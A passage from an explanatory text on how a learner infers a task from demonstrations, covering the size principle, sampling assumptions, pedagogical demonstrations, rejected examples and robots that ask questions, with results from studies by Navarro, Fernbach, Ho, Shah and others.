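| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $\theta$ at one half, counting two identical demonstrations as one restores the 4 to 1 lead of "reach the goal" over the memorised trace, but the mixed-sampling formula leaves the memorised trace ahead by about 10 to 1. To remove that lead, $\theta$ would have to fall below about 0.07. The formula makes the learner more sceptical about each demonstration, but it still treats the demonstrations as independent once the task is known, so it doesn't account for the second being a copy of the first. An observer worried about repetition should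 therefore reduce the count or model the habit directly.

### Do people adjust to how examples were obtained?

It is hard to tell from a single judgement which sampling assumption a person is making. Navarro and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who knows that Singapore and Cairns are in the tropics and wonders about Brisbane. With ten candidate ranges of latitude, the probability that Brisbane is tropical is 80% under weak sampling, 77% when $\theta$ is 0.33, and 75% under strong sampling. A learner who expected narrower ranges beforehand would also give Brisbane a lower probability. Separating the two explanations requires seeing how a person's judgements change across several sets of examples.

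Navarro and colleagues did this in two experiments on generalisation along a single dimension. Most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the weight given to each varied widely between individuals and also changed with the structure of the information they received. A group average can therefore look like moderate use of the size principle when some members use it heavily and others barely at all.

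Fernbach changed the sampling process directly. He asked 41 students at Brown University to compare two arguments for a conclusion about raccoons. One argument had a single premise about one animal, for example that lions secrete uric acid crystals. The other added the same premise about two similar animals, such as tigers and house cats. Under strong sampling, three cats suggest that the property is specific to cats, so the longer argument should be weaker. Under weak sampling, it should be slightly stronger, because it rules out the possibility that only lions have the property.

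The students read that the facts came from two people researching raccoons. In the strong-sampling group's version, the pair opened a book to random pages in a section that listed only animals with the property. In the weak-sampling group's version, they chose animals and then checked whether each had the property. A third group received the vague instructions that earlier studies had used.

| Instructions | People | Judgements that favoured the three-animal argument |
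|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling | 14 | 43% |
| Weak sampling | 13 | 73% |
| Vague | 14 | 66% |

The instructions had a statistically significant effect in the direction the size principle predicts. But even with strong sampling, people favoured the single-animal argument only 30% of the time. Fernbach suggests that reasoning about sampling takes effort, and that most people instead make a quicker judgement, treating an argument as stronger when it has more evidence. The groups were small and each person judged only four relevant pairs, so the percentages are rough. The vague condition is probably the most relevant to ordinary observers, who seldom hear how examples were chosen. People in that condition showed no sign of assuming strong sampling by default.

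In other settings, extra examples widen a category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, compared people who saw examples of one category or two. Extra examples made people who saw one category less willing to include new items, as the size principle predicts, but when people saw two categories, extra examples of a category made them more willing to assign new items to it. The reversal remained when the stimuli and the form of the question were the same.

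A standard theory of categorisation explains the second result but not the first. In this theory, people add up a new item's similarity to every stored example of each category, so they assign more doubtful items to a category with 12 examples than to one with four. The Bayesian model explains the first result but not the second, perhaps because it doesn't account for how common each category is. Frequent examples suggest that a category is common, and an ambiguous item is more likely to belong to a common category. In a third experiment, Hendrickson and colleagues found that instructions about sampling also changed the effect of adding examples.

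Someone who has watched many people lay a table and a few people clear one might judge an ambiguous action to be table-laying, but still be strict about whether it counts as laying the table correctly.

But sampling instructions don't always matter. In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that more varied contrasting examples made people generalise less when only some of the target items had a property. The effect was the same whether people assumed weak or strong sampling. When every target item had the property, the variety of the contrasting examples had no effect.

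### Demonstrators who teach

A teacher chooses demonstrations based on what the learner will conclude from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching "even numbers" with three examples. Random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2", so a good teacher would not choose it.

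Their model has three steps. It concerns rewards, but it works in the same way for tasks:

1. Work out how likely somebody who is just *doing* the task would be to produce each trace, $P_{\text{do}}(\xi \mid T)$.
2. Use Bayes' rule to work out what a learner who assumes this would conclude from each trace, $P_{\text{learn}}(T \mid \xi)$.
3. Let the teacher favour traces that lead this learner to the true task:

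$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid T) = \frac{P_{\text{learn}}(T \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{learn}}(T \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how carefully the teacher chooses traces. When $\alpha$ is zero, the teacher picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the teacher increasingly picks only the most informative traces.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with 60 people on a grid with three possible goals. They told half of them to reach the goal and the other half to show a partner where it was. Some routes passed close to another goal, so an onlooker would need longer to tell which goal was intended. On the trials where the choice of route mattered, people showing a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people told only to reach it. Those showing the goal did this even though arriving there would have identified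 it anyway.

In a second experiment with another 60 people, some coloured tiles were safe and others lost them points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile and sometimes walked back and forth between them. People showing the task revisited a location 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are only doing the task. It still recovered the true rewards better from the routes of people who were showing the task.

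### When a chosen demonstration supports a narrower task

In the small world, suppose that the candidates are "reach the goal" and "reach the goal and avoid the puddle", with equal prior probability. A teacher of the wider task knows that a dry demonstration will mislead the learner and that a trip through the puddle will settle the matter. The teacher therefore avoids dry routes. This makes a dry demonstration stronger evidence for the narrower task, provided the learner knows that the demonstrator is teaching:

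| Demonstrator | Chance of a dry demonstration if the task is only to reach the goal | Lead of the puddle task after one dry demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| Teacher with $\alpha = 1$ | 6.3% | 16 to 1 |
| Teacher with $\alpha = 2$ | 1.3% | 76 to 1 |

A chosen demonstration is stronger evidence for a narrower task than a random one when the teacher could easily have shown something the narrower task forbids but didn't. This holds only if the teacher thought of the narrower task. For example, if it never occurred to the teacher that the learner might wonder whether to avoid the puddle, a dry route is no stronger evidence for avoiding it than the same route taken by someone who wasn't teaching.

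A learner who wrongly assumes that the demonstrator is teaching will therefore infer tasks that are too narrow. If the demonstrator is only doing the task, three dry routes justify odds of 64 to 1 in favor of the puddle task, but this learner would put them at 4,096 to 1. The error is larger if the dry route is also the shortest, because the demonstrator will then take it every time for a reason unrelated to the puddle.

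The opposite mistake is to treat teaching as ordinary behaviour. Suppose a teacher wades through the puddle three times to show that getting wet is allowed. A learner who makes this mistake may think that getting wet is *required*. The task "reach the goal through the puddle" accepts 48 traces and "reach the goal" accepts 64, so the three demonstrations are about 2.4 times as likely under the first task. A better teacher would show one wet route and one dry route, which rules out both a requirement to get wet and a requirement to stay dry. The people who walked over several kinds of safe tile did something similar, which may be why a naive algorithm could learn from them.

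Teachers can also be wrong about what the learner perceives. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game and found that teaching with language suffers more than teaching by demonstration when the teacher and learner perceive the situation differently, but that demonstrations are worse at conveying nuance. For example, "Avoid the puddle" states a condition that a dry route only suggests, but a learner who can't tell the puddle from the floor can't follow that instruction and can still copy the route.

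### Rejected examples

A rejected trip through the puddle counts against every task that accepts it, even without the size principle. But the choice of rejected example matters. Of the 240 traces the puddle task rejects, 192 never reach the goal and 48 reach it wet, so a random rejected trace has only a 20% chance of ruling out "reach the goal". A teacher who deliberately picks a near miss can rule it out with the first example.

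Psychologists usually find that negative examples make people less willing to generalise. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, call this pattern robust, but they also investigate exceptions and connect them with sampling assumptions. The teaching model shows how an exception could arise. Suppose a teacher shows a trace that never reaches the goal and says it is unacceptable. The trace fails under both candidate tasks, but a teacher of the puddle task would have had a better example to offer. With $\alpha$ at 1, the choice therefore favours "reach the goal" by 1.5 to 1 and makes the learner more willing to accept a wet route.

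Shah and colleagues added rejected demonstrations to their table-setting model. Of the $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, $2^N - 1$ break a formula with $N$ clauses. If these are equally likely, then for a formula that correctly rejects a rejected demonstration:

$$P(\xi \mid \text{formula}, \text{rejected}) \propto \frac{2^N}{2^N - 1}$$

A formula that wrongly accepts the demonstration gets a small fixed value instead. This is the generalised size principle for failures, with a random-success rate of $2^{-N}$.

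| Clauses in the formula | Relative likelihood of an accepted demonstration | Relative likelihood of a rejected demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1.0002 |

Rejected demonstrations reverse the size preference and favour shorter formulas, because a formula that rejects fewer possibilities gives each rejected possibility a higher probability. This effect is weak. It is at most a factor of 2 per demonstration, and it almost disappears once a formula has several clauses. In practice, rejected demonstrations help by eliminating formulas that accept them.

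Rejected demonstrations don't rule out needless clauses. If a clause holds in every accepted demonstration, adding it to the formula can't make the formula accept something it should reject. Only an accepted demonstration that breaks the clause counts against it.

Shah and colleagues' test on simulated air combat exercises had this problem. An expert watched 24 exercises and judged whether each had met three objectives. The model learned from 18 exercises at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. Under the chains prior, its F1 scores for the three objectives were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48, and tended simply to predict the most common verdict.

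The predictions were better than the explanations. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither was part of the objective, but both had often happened in successful exercises. An observer using this formula would give a failing grade to a group of pilots that kept all its aircraft by avoiding a fight.

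### Asking about the doubtful cases

A learner who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative example. In the small world, two questions separate the main candidates after a single dry demonstration:

| Task | Is a wet route to the goal acceptable? | Is a different dry route acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | No | Yes |
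| Exactly the trace shown | No | No |

By comparison, three different dry demonstrations make the puddle task only twice as probable as "reach the goal" when the observer uses a size prior.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* applies this idea to robots. After watching two demonstrations, the robot performs the task in a way whose estimated chance of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50%, and a person says whether it was acceptable. In the paper's example, the robot assigns a 70% probability to the rule that it only has to put down a bowl, and 30% to a rule that the plate must go first. Putting down the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both rules, so a cautious robot would do that every time and never learn whether the plate was necessary. Putting down only the bowl would satisfy just the first rule, so the person's answer would show which rule is correct.

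The researchers compared this method with learning from demonstrations alone in simulations, using 200 randomly chosen tasks for each number of questions from one to six. Both methods received the same total number of examples and were about equally confident by the end. But the robot that asked questions inferred tasks closer to the true ones, and its advantage grew with more examples. The robot that only watched was sometimes confident and wrong. The researchers suggest that identical demonstrations led it to infer too many conditions, which is the same error as memorising a trace that appears twice.

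In the user study, 27 people each taught a robot to set a table, using two demonstrations and three questions. The robot never set the table incorrectly in the final tests, but the true formula was the most probable one for only 16 of the 27 people. A robot that has inferred too many conditions can still set a table correctly. The robot recovered the true formula for 14 of 21 people when every object had to go on the table, and for two of six when the fork and knife were optional. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a bias towards extra conditions should do the most harm when objects are optional.

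The scoring may have contributed, because the model scores an acceptable performance by the robot as if it were a demonstration, which favours longer formulas. But the robot chose that performance itself and would have done the same thing whatever the true task was. This is weak sampling, which gives no reason to prefer longer formulas. In the small world, if the robot tries a new dry route and the person accepts it, that is no evidence about whether the puddle matters. Scoring the route as a demonstration would wrongly favour the puddle task by 4 to 1.

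More recent work also uses people's comparisons of traces. In *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Ameesh Shah (2026) learns automata by combining *membership queries*, which ask whether a trace is acceptable, with *preference queries*, which ask which of two traces is better. On seven standard test automata, adding preference queries hardly changed the number of membership queries for the simpler automata but changed it more for the complicated ones. The method needed more queries as the rate of wrong answers rose. An observer who can ask enough of these questions can test directly whether a task is too wide or too narrow, without assuming anything about how a demonstrator chooses what to do.
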